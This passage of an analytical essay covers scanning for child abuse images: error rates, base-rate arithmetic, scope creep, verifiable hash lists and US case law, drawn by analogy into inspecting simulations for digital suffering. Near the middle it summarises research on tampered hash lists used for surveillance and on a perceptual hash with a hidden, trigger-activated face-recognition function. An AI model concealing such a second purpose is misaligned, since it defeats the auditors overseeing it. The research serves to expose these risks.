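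West Virginia sued Apple separately in February 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. In *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, the attorney general's office called this the first such suit by a government agency and argued that Apple can't claim to be a passive carrier of abuse images when it controls the phone, the software and the storage.

Apple tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that its reports to NCMEC meant it was "acting under" a federal officer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia sent the case back to state court on 7 July in its *Mem. Op. and Order Remanding Case* (2026), even though precedent required it to interpret the rule on such transfers broadly. Apple has given notice that it will appeal, according to WOAY's *Federal judge rules that West Virginia’s lawsuit against Apple will remain*. Apple also argues that a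 court order to search its customers' content would conflict with the Fourth Amendment, Legal Newsline reported.

The California case depended on who can be sued, and the West Virginia case has so far been about which court should hear it. Neither court has decided whether Apple was wrong to drop the scanner.

Apple's opponents rely heavily on the number of reports it makes. In 2023 it sent NCMEC 267 reports, while Google sent 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. Heat Initiative (2026) counts fewer than 300 from Apple in 2025, when Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made over a million. These figures show that Apple hardly looks for abuse images, but they can't be used to estimate how many it stores, because a social network where strangers share pictures will produce more reports than private photo storage even if both companies search equally hard.

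In 2020 Eric Friedman, an Apple executive, told a colleague in a private message that he believed Apple was the "greatest" platform for distributing abuse material. This was one employee's opinion, but he was better placed than most outsiders to judge.

Heat Initiative suspects a financial motive. It estimates that Apple earned about $150 million over five years from customers in the United States, Britain and Australia who store abuse images in iCloud. Even if the estimate is right, that is about $30 million a year, while Apple's yearly revenue is around $400 billion. Apple more likely worried about the many innocent customers who buy iPhones because they trust the devices.

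### Why no such list could exist for suffering

Apple's photo scanner depends on a list of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. NCMEC's analysts can make such a list because a person can recognise abuse by looking at a picture, whereas nobody can recognise suffering by looking at a program.

If scientists one day worked out which programs can suffer, inspectors could take the fingerprint of a particular digital mind and search for copies of it, much as companies search for copies of a picture. This might be useful if people traded such minds online. But a match would show only that a mind capable of suffering was on the computer, and the inspector would still have to find out what was happening to it. An abuse image has the same content on every computer, whereas the same mind could be happy on one computer and in agony on another, or could sit in storage and feel nothing.

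If scientists instead tried to list painful states by taking snapshots of minds as they suffered, each snapshot would match little except an exact replay of that moment, because a running mind constantly changes. To catch other cases, the fingerprint would have to stay the same across different instances of pain. Apple could train NeuralHash to ignore cropping and colour because everyone agrees that a cropped photo is still the same photo, but nobody knows which changes to a program would leave its suffering the same. Two programs with entirely different code might feel the same pain, and a small edit to either might end it. A tool that could correctly identify which changes preserve suffering would already be able to detect suffering, so its makers wouldn't need the list.

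Without a list, inspection also loses much of the privacy that Apple's cryptography offered. Apple's system could rule out a picture of a dog from its fingerprint alone, but an inspector could not rule out an unfamiliar program that way.

Communication Safety is the better model here, since it works without a list and keeps its findings on the device. A similar program could warn the owner of a computer that a simulation might contain a suffering being, and tell nobody else. A researcher who hadn't considered the possibility might stop the simulation, but an owner who wanted the being to suffer would dismiss the warning.

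To catch that owner, the inspecting program would have to report to someone outside, and it would then need protections against error like Apple's. A threshold like Apple's would help very little, because it works only if errors are independent. An inspector based on a mistaken theory of consciousness could make the same mistake about every program it examined, so 30 flags might be no stronger evidence than one.

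## How often detection is wrong, and what that means for detecting suffering

Published error rates for scanning range from one in 50 billion to one in five. Part of that gap is real, because comparing fingerprints is much easier than judging a conversation. The rest comes from people counting different things as errors and dividing them by different totals.

Suppose a detector checks a million innocent photos and ten abusive ones. It flags all ten abusive photos and also ten innocent ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent photos it flags, is one in 100,000, but half of its flags are wrong. Both figures are accurate, so a supporter of scanning can quote the first and an opponent the second.

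### Known images

Most of the figures from real use come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which reviews the temporary exemption for voluntary scanning. Five companies told the Commission about their errors in 2023 and 2024. None used the required standard form, which they said had arrived too late, and they didn't all count errors in the same way.

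| Company | Errors in 2023 | Errors in 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) | Hash matches that a human reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) | Decisions that Meta reversed after users appealed |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Account restrictions reversed on appeal |
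| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | Too little data, according to Microsoft |

Google's figures are the most useful for hash matching, because they cover only that technology and people checked the flags. Reviewers rejected about one match in 90 in 2023 and one in 180 in 2024, but the numbers are small enough that the improvement could be chance. A rejected match isn't always a software error, since the software may have correctly matched a picture that should never have been on the list.

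Meta's lower rate probably understates its errors. In 2024 users appealed against about 76,900 of its decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. That count leaves out wrong decisions against users who were too embarrassed to appeal or who opened another account instead.

Levy and Robinson cite the figure of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. The Commission takes it from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped to develop PhotoDNA. The Commission doesn't say whether the 50 billion are photos or comparisons between a photo and one entry on the list. If they are comparisons, the chance of a false match rises with the length of the list. A photo checked against the 12.1 million fingerprints that NCMEC shares would then have about a one in 4,000 chance of a false match.

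Microsoft's totals make that second reading look unlikely. In 2023 it processed over 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified about 32,000 as abuse material. A rate of one false match in 4,000 photos could have left it with nearly three million false matches to discard.

The same totals show how Google's one error in 90 flags can be compatible with a tiny false-positive rate. If about 1% of Microsoft's flags were also wrong, it would have wrongly flagged about 320 items out of 11.7 billion, or one in 36 million. Microsoft gave the Commission no error rate, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that hash matching rarely goes wrong in ordinary use, even if the laboratory figure is too optimistic.

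### New images

There is much less evidence about classifiers. The Commission writes that companies can set the classifiers' accuracy well above 90%, but its only specific figure comes from Thorn, an American nonprofit that develops and sells detection software. Thorn announced in 2021 that its classifier could reach 99% precision, which the Commission equates with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

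Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Both of Thorn's figures can be true, but only if abuse material is common in the test. If a test has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them abusive, and the classifier detects 90% of the abusive ones, it flags 900 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags nine of the 9,000 innocent images. Nine errors in 909 flags is about 1%, so the precision is about 99%. In most people's private messages, far fewer than one picture in ten shows abuse, so the same classifier would have a much lower precision.

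The companies' own reports don't include a separate error rate for classifiers that detect new abuse images. Google uses classifiers too, but the error figures it gave the Commission cover only hash matching. Yubo, a social app for young people, gave one error figure for new images and grooming combined. It reported 742 cases of new abuse material and 3,742 of grooming in 2024, so the combined figure mostly reflects how well it detects grooming.

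### Grooming

A grooming detector scores a conversation on a series of characteristics and combines the scores into a probability. The company decides how high the probability must be before a moderator reviews the conversation. A lower threshold catches more groomers but also exposes more innocent conversations to moderators, so any error rate depends partly on the threshold the company chose.

Yubo's moderators took no action in 20% of flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024, and Yubo describes the 2024 result as 87% accuracy. If Yubo's 3,742 grooming cases are the 87% that moderators confirmed, moderators also read about 560 conversations that they judged harmless or too unclear to act on. The 87% figure doesn't show how many groomers the software missed. It also doesn't show that everyone in the confirmed cases was guilty, because "confirmed" means only that a moderator agreed with the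 software.

The Commission also cites a 2025 research review by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, which found that machine learning can detect grooming with 92% accuracy. Accuracy here means the share of all conversations, including innocent ones, that are classified correctly. This measure can be misleading when grooming is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involved grooming, a program that never flagged anyone would miss every case and still be 99.9% accurate.

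The Commission concluded that it had too little data to determine whether voluntary scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* argues that making the exemption permanent on such evidence would be reckless. Breyer has a good point about grooming and new images, because a lack of evidence that a detector does harm doesn't show that it works well. His objection is weaker for hash matching, where Google's reviewers measured errors and found few.

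### What the police mean by "not criminal"

Opponents of scanning often cite a much higher figure from Germany. Its Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner for child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. The proportion was similar in 2023, when the BKA found 89,336 reports relevant, according to a parliamentary document (Bundestag, 2025). *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day, about half of them not criminally relevant.

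Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party whom Meister quotes, calls nearly half of the reports false and says they intrude on the privacy of minors in particular. The detectives' union BDK uses the same statistics to defend voluntary scanning, because they also show about 100,000 reports of likely crimes. (The union opposes compulsory scanning.)

Neither side's figure measures how often a scanner was wrong. The BKA counts a report as not criminally relevant if what the company sent isn't a crime in Germany, and that can happen in several ways:

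- The software mistook an innocent picture for a listed one, or a classifier misjudged it.
- The software worked correctly, but the list contained a picture that didn't belong there.
- The picture is illegal in the United States, where the company had to report it, but not in Germany. German law exempts some intimate pictures that older teenagers make by consent for their own use, for example.
- The report lacks enough context to show that anyone committed a crime.

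Only the first of these is a false positive in the ordinary sense, and the BKA's total doesn't show how common it is. The total also leaves out errors that a company's moderator caught before sending a report. A scanner could therefore be much better or somewhat worse than the German figures suggest. It would help if the police sorted the 99,375 reports by the reason they set each one aside.

The share of reports that become cases is even less suitable as an error rate. The BKA's president said in heise online's *Sexual abuse* that it passed cases to state authorities only about 16,000 times in 2024. That is about 8% of the reports, but the other 92% weren't necessarily worthless. He also said that 75% of leads allowed the police to identify a suspect, so untraceable users can't explain the whole gap. Many of the reports probably concerned the same people.

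Other countries gave the Commission similar warnings. Swedish police may combine several company reports about one user into a single police report, and some company reports describe nothing that Swedish law forbids. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Belgium's total fell from 11,910 to 4,284 in one year, but the second figure includes only reports that the police could act on. Latvia listed 30 reports for 2024, while NCMEC counted 6,618 concerning the country. Latvia leaves out any report that doesn't lead to criminal proceedings, and only some of the reports it receives show a link to Latvia. Dividing Latvia's count by NCMEC's would therefore wrongly suggest that scanners are mistaken more than 99% of the time.

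Reports can be false. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a case in which the BKA itself made the mistake. It told the hosting company Flokinet that two web addresses led to child abuse material and urged it to remove them. One led to a video of the composer Hans Zimmer at work, the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. The BKA had automatically collected links from criminal websites and sent them out unchecked. It withdrew the notice a few days later, after a journalist had asked about it. The case did not involve scanning private messages, but it shows how easily a false accusation can be sent when nobody checks the material, and how quickly it can be corrected once someone does.

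### Why rare crimes produce many false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare. How often the target occurs is called its base rate.

Suppose a service checks a billion images, of which one in a million shows abuse. (Microsoft identified 2.7 items per million as abuse material in both 2023 and 2024, so this is not an extreme assumption.) Its classifier detects 90% of the abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, which is the false-positive rate given for Thorn's classifier. It finds 900 of the 1,000 abuse images but also flags about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is right.

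If the classifier instead flagged one in a million innocent images, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly half of its flags would be correct.

In a hypothetical set of ten million private simulations, one in 10,000 contains a being that suffers. An inspector detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Hypothetical search | Real cases | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
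|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion images, 0.1% of innocent ones flagged | 1,000 | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| A billion images, one in a million innocent ones flagged | 1,000 | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| Ten million simulations, 1% of harmless ones flagged | 1,000 | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |

Suffering is a hundred times more common in the third case than abuse images are in the first two, but the inspector still raises more than a hundred false alarms for every victim it finds. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless simulations.

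This arithmetic is a strong objection to using classifiers on everyone's messages. Somebody who sent 10,000 innocent photos could expect the classifier in the first case to flag ten of them. The scientists who wrote to the EU in 2026 expected error rates of at least a few percent for new material and grooming, which would mean far more false alarms. But the objection hardly applies to hash matching. If PhotoDNA really errs once in 50 billion photos, scanning a billion photos would most likely produce no false alarms.

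Supporters of classifiers can answer that a flag only starts an investigation. If a moderator needed ten seconds for each of the million false alarms, one person could clear them in under two years of full-time work, and a large company could easily pay for that. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because strangers would look at a million private pictures to find 900 illegal ones. A company could reduce this by running a second classifier on the flagged pictures. How much that helps depends on whether the two classifiers make different mistakes, and Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have depended on the same condition.

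Searching fewer people helps more. Suppose police have good reason to suspect certain users, and one in 100 of those users' images shows abuse. In a million such images, the classifier from the first case would find 9,000 of the 10,000 abuse images and wrongly flag 990 others. About 90% of its flags would be right, with the same software. The targeted searches that the European Parliament demanded therefore have a statistical advantage as well as a legal one.

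### No confirmed cases of suffering

The simulation example differs from the image examples in its numbers, but more basically in whether people can identify the false positives. A moderator can open a million flagged photos and discard the innocent ones, but nobody could do the same with 100,000 flagged simulations, because a person who examined one wouldn't know whether anything in it was suffering.

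For the same reason, nobody could replace the invented error rates with real ones. To find out whether an inspector detects 90% of suffering simulations, its makers would need a collection of simulations known to contain suffering, and there are no confirmed cases. To measure false alarms, they would need simulations known to be free of suffering. Those are easier to find, since almost everyone would accept a spreadsheet or a weather model as an example. But an inspector that cleared every spreadsheet might still be wrong about most of the programs it was meant to judge, which are those that behave like animals or people.

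The base rate is also unknown, and the number of flags wouldn't reveal it. In the example, the inspector raises 100,890 flags. It would raise the same number if none of the ten million simulations contained suffering and it wrongly flagged 1.0089% of them instead of 1%, so its operators couldn't tell whether they had found 900 victims or none.

Researchers usually look for signs of consciousness in AI systems by starting from theories of human consciousness, working out which features matter in each theory, and checking whether a program has them. One such feature is a shared workspace that makes information available to many parts of the system at once. The results depend heavily on which theory one believes. Going by the probabilities that Chandaria and colleagues calculated, an inspector that flagged anything above 0.5 would flag current language models on some assumptions but not others.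 Even a reliable test for consciousness would not show whether a program was suffering.

A program's statements about itself cannot replace confirmed cases. A language model trained on many human descriptions of pain could produce one without feeling anything, and its developers can train it to deny having feelings.

The nearest thing to a confirmed case would come from human volunteers. Scientists could record their brains while they report when they are in pain, train a detector on the recordings, and run it on a detailed simulation of a human brain. If the simulation worked like a real brain, the detector would at least be checking for the right patterns. The results would be useful evidence for anyone who already thinks a simulated brain can feel, which is disputed. The method would be much less useful for a language model or an invented creature, which might have no parts corresponding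 to those recorded.

Inspecting only suspected computers could make alarms more reliable for simulations, as it does for images. If a judge allowed inspections of 1,000 computers and one in ten contained a suffering being, the inspector in the example would find 90 victims and raise nine false alarms. But this works only if the judge's grounds for suspicion do make suffering more likely. Police can learn from experience which clues point to abuse images because they eventually see what is on the suspect's phone, but they would have no such experience with simulations.

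Grooming is a partial precedent for this difficulty, because moderators must infer what an adult intends and may get it wrong. The adult's later actions, such as asking for a picture or trying to arrange a meeting, can sometimes settle the question. AI-generated abuse images are a closer precedent. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before, and the Commission notes that investigators struggle to tell whether such images show a real child. They can see what a picture depicts and still not know whether there is a victim to rescue. But that question has an answer in the physical world, which police can confirm by finding the child.

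Image detectors also get better with use. Each time a moderator rejects a flag, the developers have another labelled example to train on, and the Commission expects error rates to fall partly for this reason. The makers of a suffering detector would get no such corrections. They could retrain it on reviewers' opinions, but it would then learn to predict those opinions rather than to detect suffering.

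Appeals would face the same lack of evidence. If a company wrongly removes someone's holiday photo, the owner can ask a person to look at it again. The owner of a flagged simulation could also ask for a second opinion, but nobody could verify it any better than the first.

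## Whether inspection stays within its first purpose

Scope expansion is the later use of a scanning system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. When Apple and others proposed ways to scan encrypted content, civil-society groups were especially alarmed that the search would quickly spread to other material, particularly under pressure from foreign governments, according to Scheffler and Mayer (2023). That fear combines three claims:

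- The software could search for something else.
- Governments would ask for that.
- Companies would be unable to refuse.

The evidence for the technical claim is strong. The evidence about governments and companies is more mixed.

### What the software could find

A matching program compares numbers the same way whether they came from an abuse image or a protest poster. Abelson and colleagues conclude that only policy limits such a scanner to abuse images, and that a software update would be enough to extend it from pictures to text or speech.

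*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022) tested experimentally whether someone who tampered with the list that scanners check pictures against could use people's phones to watch chosen places. Altering 5% of the list was enough for a surveillance rate above 40%. Scanners that detected illegal pictures more robustly were also easier to misuse in this way.

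Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, built a perceptual hash that finds copies of pictures but also secretly recognises one chosen person's face. The second purpose is harder to notice because the hash does not work as a general face detector. Adding a single illegal-looking image to the list of images being searched for switches the hidden function on.

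An audit is more likely to catch the first kind of tampering. Five percent of the American list would have been about 27,000 files in 2023, and reviewers would probably notice that many if the pictures looked innocent, but they would have no reason to question one picture that looked as if it belonged. However, whoever planted the face recognition would have to supply the hashing software and get access to the matches, so the main suspect would be the company or a government working with it.

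Engineers can build machines that are hard to repurpose. Abelson and colleagues mention speed cameras that detect only speeding at one location, and copiers that refuse to copy banknotes. A scanner for abuse images can't be restricted as firmly, because its list of known images has to grow as investigators find new ones.

### Where the scope grew and where it stayed fixed

Microsoft introduced PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known abuse images, and companies later used the same technique against terrorism. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, separate from the existing list for abuse material. In 2019, Facebook published the code for PDQ, a perceptual hash for both kinds of material.

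In 2022 NCMEC also added a separate list by launching Take It Down, which lets victims submit fingerprints of nude or sexual images of themselves so that companies can remove the images. Take It Down received more than 166,000 fingerprints in 2024, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*.

There is good evidence that NCMEC's original list has kept to its purpose. In 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix, a content-moderation company, to audit it. Concentrix (2024) reported that moderators checked all 538,922 images and videos twice and queried only 59. Fifty didn't meet the legal definition of child pornography, five were drawings, two wouldn't play, and two showed people who might have been adults. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days. Concentrix doesn't say what the fifty showed. Fifty pictures would be enough to run a small search for political material, but ordinary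 mistakes are a likelier explanation.

In Britain, a court order extended a filter built to block abuse material to piracy. BT, the country's largest internet provider, built Cleanfeed in 2004 to block web pages on the IWF's list. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to make BT use it against Newzbin2, a piracy site. The judge noted that BT already had the technology and was using it for another purpose. Cleanfeed blocked web addresses and didn't search anyone's files, but the reasoning would apply just as well to a scanner.

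| System | First purpose | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's original list | Known abuse images | Unchanged when Concentrix audited it in 2023 |
| The EU's exemption for voluntary scanning | Child sexual abuse | Still limited to child sexual abuse in 2026 |
| Perceptual hashing | Known abuse images | Companies extended it to terrorist material |
| NCMEC's sharing of fingerprints | Known abuse images | NCMEC added a list of images that victims submit |
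| The American duty to report | Abuse material | A 2024 law added online enticement and child sex trafficking |
| BT's Cleanfeed | Web pages with abuse material | A court extended it to a piracy site |
| Yahoo's email filters | Abuse images and spam | Accounts differ on whether they served a terrorism search |

The scope stayed fixed in two of these cases and grew in four, with Yahoo in dispute. These counts don't show how often scanning expands, because people are more likely to write about systems that grew. It is more informative that all four grew openly, through a new list, a statute or a court order, and that two of the additions still protected children. The law on reporting had a large effect. NCMEC received more than four times as many reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 as in 2024.

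None of the cases in the table involves someone secretly adding political pictures to an abuse list. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful secret addition would not appear there. The audit is better evidence because Concentrix looked at every file.

### What officials have asked for

Police have already asked to use abuse scanning more widely. In July 2022, weeks after the European Commission proposed its regulation on online child sexual abuse, Europol's director met the Commission's head of home affairs. Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023) obtained the minutes and reported in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* that Europol wanted unfiltered access to the data that scanning would produce, and wanted the technology applied to other crimes. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* quotes the minutes: "All data is useful and should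 be passed to law enforcement."

Europol's interest is understandable, because its investigators deal with many serious crimes and about 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, according to a 2025 document from the Council of the EU. Computer Weekly's *Europol seeks evidence of encryption on crime enforcement* reported that police chiefs from 32 countries warned in April 2024 that encryption was obstructing cases of murder, drug trafficking, economic crime and terrorism as well as child abuse. But they were complaining about encryption in general, and a police chief who wants access to a suspect's messages doesn't necessarily want to scan everyone's.

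Some governments had a wider purpose in mind from the start. Abelson and colleagues point out that in 2020 the EU, unlike Apple, was already discussing terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse. They also expected pressure to add face recognition, because NCMEC looks for missing children as well as abused ones.

But the exemption that the EU renewed in July 2026, four years after Europol's request, still covers only child sexual abuse. Legislators and courts can refuse such requests, and in Europe they have had good reason to, because each new purpose would make an already contested search harder to defend as proportionate.

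### Whether a company can refuse

In the most troubling American case, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court secretly ordered Yahoo in 2015 to search email for a digital "signature" that officials linked to a state-sponsored terrorist group. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Yahoo had used a system meant for finding abuse images and spam, according to a summary by Stanford Law School.

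Former employees gave Reuters a different account, describing a separate program deep in the mail servers' operating system, according to Fortune's *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016). The abuse filters couldn't have carried out the search alone, because they checked only images and video, and this search covered text. The Mercury News reported that Yahoo called an earlier Reuters story misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. Officials said the collection had ended.

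If the Times's sources were right, an abuse scanner became an intelligence tool without the public knowing. If the former employees were right instead, the government got its search without reusing the scanner, which would mean that refusing to build abuse scanners offers less protection than critics hope. In either case, Yahoo seems to have complied with an order it was not allowed to disclose. Its security staff found the program, then dropped their investigation when they learned the chief executive had approved it.

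In 2016 Apple refused to write software to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to a gunman in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI eventually dropped its demand. American companies have successfully argued in court that forcing them to write new code violates their rights. That argument would be weaker for a company that already had a scanner, because adding a fingerprint to its list requires no new code. The judge in the Cleanfeed case reasoned similarly.

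Refusing a government demand to repurpose a scanner is harder in some countries than in others. In 2021 Abelson and colleagues wrote that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that could force companies to redirect existing scanners. A company could still withdraw a product, as Apple did with its encrypted storage setting in Britain, but its customers would then lose the protection it gave them. Companies can therefore sometimes refuse, though a small company facing a secret order may have little choice.

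### What a user could verify about a hidden list

If a scanner's list must stay secret, users need some other way to know that nobody has tampered with it. Levy and Robinson considered this problem "relatively simple to fix" with their single audited list, and Apple's two-jurisdiction rule had a similar aim.

Apple's original design still had a gap. Apple would fill empty places in its encrypted list with random values, and an auditor couldn't tell whether one of those values was random or the disguised fingerprint of an extra picture. Canetti and Kaptchuk pointed this out in the week after the announcement, in *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, and thought it would be fairly easy to correct.

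They also proposed letting the public check the list with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Apple could prove that its hidden list was the one NCMEC had supplied, and a phone could refuse to take part if the proof failed. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three further checks, which they describe as practical and efficient: having outside groups approve the list, proving that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and eventually telling users about false matches.

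| What a user could verify | What would remain a matter of trust |
|---|---|
| Apple's list is the one that NCMEC supplied | NCMEC put only abuse images on it |
| Named outside groups approved the list | The groups checked it carefully and free from pressure |
| A particular lawful photo is not on the list | Nobody listed a different photo of the same event |
| A nudity detector would flag every listed picture | The detector is accurate and the pictures show children |
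| Police, courts and companies signed for each picture they handled | The signers were honest |
| The service eventually tells users about false matches | Nobody misuses the photos before then |

If a campaigner worries that a government has listed a famous photo of the Tiananmen Square protests, a proof could show whether the photo is on the list without exposing any abuse image. The proof would not cover a less famous photo from the same afternoon, which the campaigner might not think to ask about.

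Canetti and Kaptchuk explain that nobody can write a technical definition of abuse material for a computer to apply, so a proof about what the pictures show has to rely on a substitute, such as nudity or a record of who handled the picture. Scheffler and colleagues likewise accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list.

These checks also cover the list better than they cover the matching software. The hidden face recognition that Jain and colleagues built could pass all of them, since the picture that activates it looks as though it belongs on the list. Outsiders would need to examine how the company trained its hashing software, and ideally repeat the training themselves.

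No proof can stop a government from openly demanding a wider search, as Canetti and Kaptchuk acknowledge. But public checks could make a secret demand much harder to carry out. If phones rejected any list that outside groups hadn't approved, an official who wanted to add a political picture would have to persuade those groups or change the software on the phones. Either way, more people would know about the demand, and one of them might object.

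### Wider purposes for inspecting computers

There is less need to guess what else the authorities might look for in private simulations. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if most citizens and most economic activity move inside computers, other laws may have to apply there too, such as those on minimum wages, worker safety, gambling, prostitution and drugs. They also suggest that regulators may need to monitor an AI's private thoughts, because a powerful AI could create a conscious being within its own mind and abuse it.

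Some of this expansion could be good. If digital workers can suffer, it would be hard to defend a law that protected them from torture but let employers run them in dangerous or miserable conditions. Humans have workplace safety laws for the same reason.

The argument for inspecting private computers began with victims who suffer grave harm and can't report it. Gambling usually involves people who could complain, and paying less than the minimum wage is less serious than torture. A voter might accept a search for simulated minds being tortured but reject one for illegal card games. Once inspectors have access to every computer, though, adding a search for card games would cost little, and officials could point out that the equipment already exists.

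Bostrom and Shulman describe the inspector as reporting whether criminal activity is taking place. On that wording, it would cover the whole criminal law, and legislators would widen the search every time they created a new crime that someone could commit on a computer. Nobody would have to edit the inspector or ask voters whether they still approved. A narrower design would name one offence and require a separate law before anyone added another.

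### Whether open source code would hold the inspector to one rule

Publishing the inspector's source code, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, would help if people could read the rule in the code. If the code included a line to search for gambling, a programmer could find it and tell a newspaper.

The inspector would probably not work that way, because it would have to make difficult judgements about unfamiliar programs. Today's AI systems make such judgements using billions of numbers set during training. Publishing those numbers lets other people run the system, but doesn't let them determine everything it will look for. Jain and colleagues hid a second purpose in a much smaller model.

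Publishing the training data and instructions as well would be a stronger safeguard. Independent groups could train their own inspector from the same material and compare its verdicts with the original's. They would still have to test both on a wide range of programs, since a hidden purpose might affect the verdict only for the one person or program the original was meant to find.

### Who would define suffering

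NCMEC's analysts apply a definition in federal law, and Concentrix's moderators could apply it too and reach the same answer on almost every file. An audit of an inspector that checks simulations for suffering would be much less conclusive. If auditors disagreed with a tenth of its verdicts, the inspector might be faulty, someone might have widened its purpose, or the auditors might hold a different theory of consciousness.

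Legislators could write the definition themselves, but they would be choosing between scientific theories by majority vote. They could appoint a panel of scientists instead, though whoever chose the members would have a lot of influence over the result. The inspector's developers are a worse choice if they also sell AI systems. A company that rents out digital workers would want a definition that excluded those workers, so commercial pressure could narrow the search as well as widen it.

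A vague definition also lets the search grow without any visible change of purpose. Suppose an inspection tool estimates the chance that each program is suffering and flags the 1,000 programs above 50%. The agency in charge then lowers the threshold to 10%, and the tool flags 50,000. The law's stated target is still suffering, and nothing has been added to any list. The agency could defend the change as caution, perhaps sincerely. If someone adds a protest photo to a list of confirmed abuse images, a critic can at least point to the photo and show that it doesn't belong.

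Vagueness also makes pretexts easier to invent. An official who wanted to see a journalist's files could claim that the journalist's AI assistant might be in pain, and nobody could prove otherwise. A false claim that the computer held a listed abuse image would be easier to expose, because investigators could compare the files with the list.

A fixed public collection of sample programs could make changes to the inspector visible, if the inspector's verdict on each sample were published after every change. People would notice at once if a new version began to flag a chess program or an ordinary chatbot, even if they didn't know which programs really suffer. But the developers could train the inspector to keep giving the same answers on the public samples while treating other programs differently. Keeping some of the samples secret would make that harder, though the public would then have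 to trust whoever kept them.

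## Whether a simulated victim counts in law

The law doesn't yet treat a program as someone who can be harmed, so an automated inspector that finds a simulated victim may have no crime to report. American courts have come closest to deciding whether such a victim counts in cases about private abuse images that show no real child. The outcomes of those cases have depended largely on whether the material had a victim. A federal appeals court reviewed them in an August 2026 opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints in full.

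### Obscene films in a private house

Police searching Robert Stanley's house in Georgia for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film. The state convicted him of possessing them. He appealed on free speech grounds under the First Amendment, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favor in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).

Obscenity is a narrow legal category that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Under a test the Court adopted in 1973, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A state may ban the sale of such works, but under *Stanley* it may not punish someone merely for having them at home.

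Georgia had argued that it could protect Stanley's mind from the films. The U.S. Supreme Court suspected that this was only a claim to control "the moral content of a person's thoughts". Stanley won on two grounds, the privacy of the home and the freedom to think what he liked there. Both are much weaker defences when somebody else is being hurt, and the Court accepted in a footnote that compelling reasons might justify banning the possession of other materials. Later rulings held that the right to keep obscene films at home does not include a right to buy them, import them or carry them across state lines.

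### Why real children changed the answer

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against promoting sexual performances by children. The defendant had sold two films to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court had thrown out the conviction because the law also covered works that weren't obscene, such as medical books. Justice White, writing for the Court, treated abuse material as a separate category, which a state may ban whether or not it is obscene.

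White gave five reasons:

- The state has an interest of the highest importance in protecting children from sexual exploitation.
- The material is a permanent record of the child's abuse, and circulating it makes the harm worse.
- Selling it gives people a financial motive to make more.
- Its value as expression is very small.
- Earlier cases had already allowed the Court to place whole categories of speech outside the First Amendment.

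The second reason explains why the ruling covers sellers as well as the people who make the films. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *New York v. Ferber* notes that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would not have required an exception even for works of serious value. That makes sense if the objection is to the harm done to the child, which artistic merit doesn't undo.

*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the same reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Clyde Osborne's house, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Court disagreed because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market that led to their abuse, not to regulate Osborne's thoughts. The Court added that offenders use such pictures to persuade other children to take part in sexual activity.

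Unlike the others, the last point doesn't depend on who is in the picture, because an offender could use a drawing or a computer-generated image for the same purpose. The government later relied heavily on this argument, with little success.

### Images without a child

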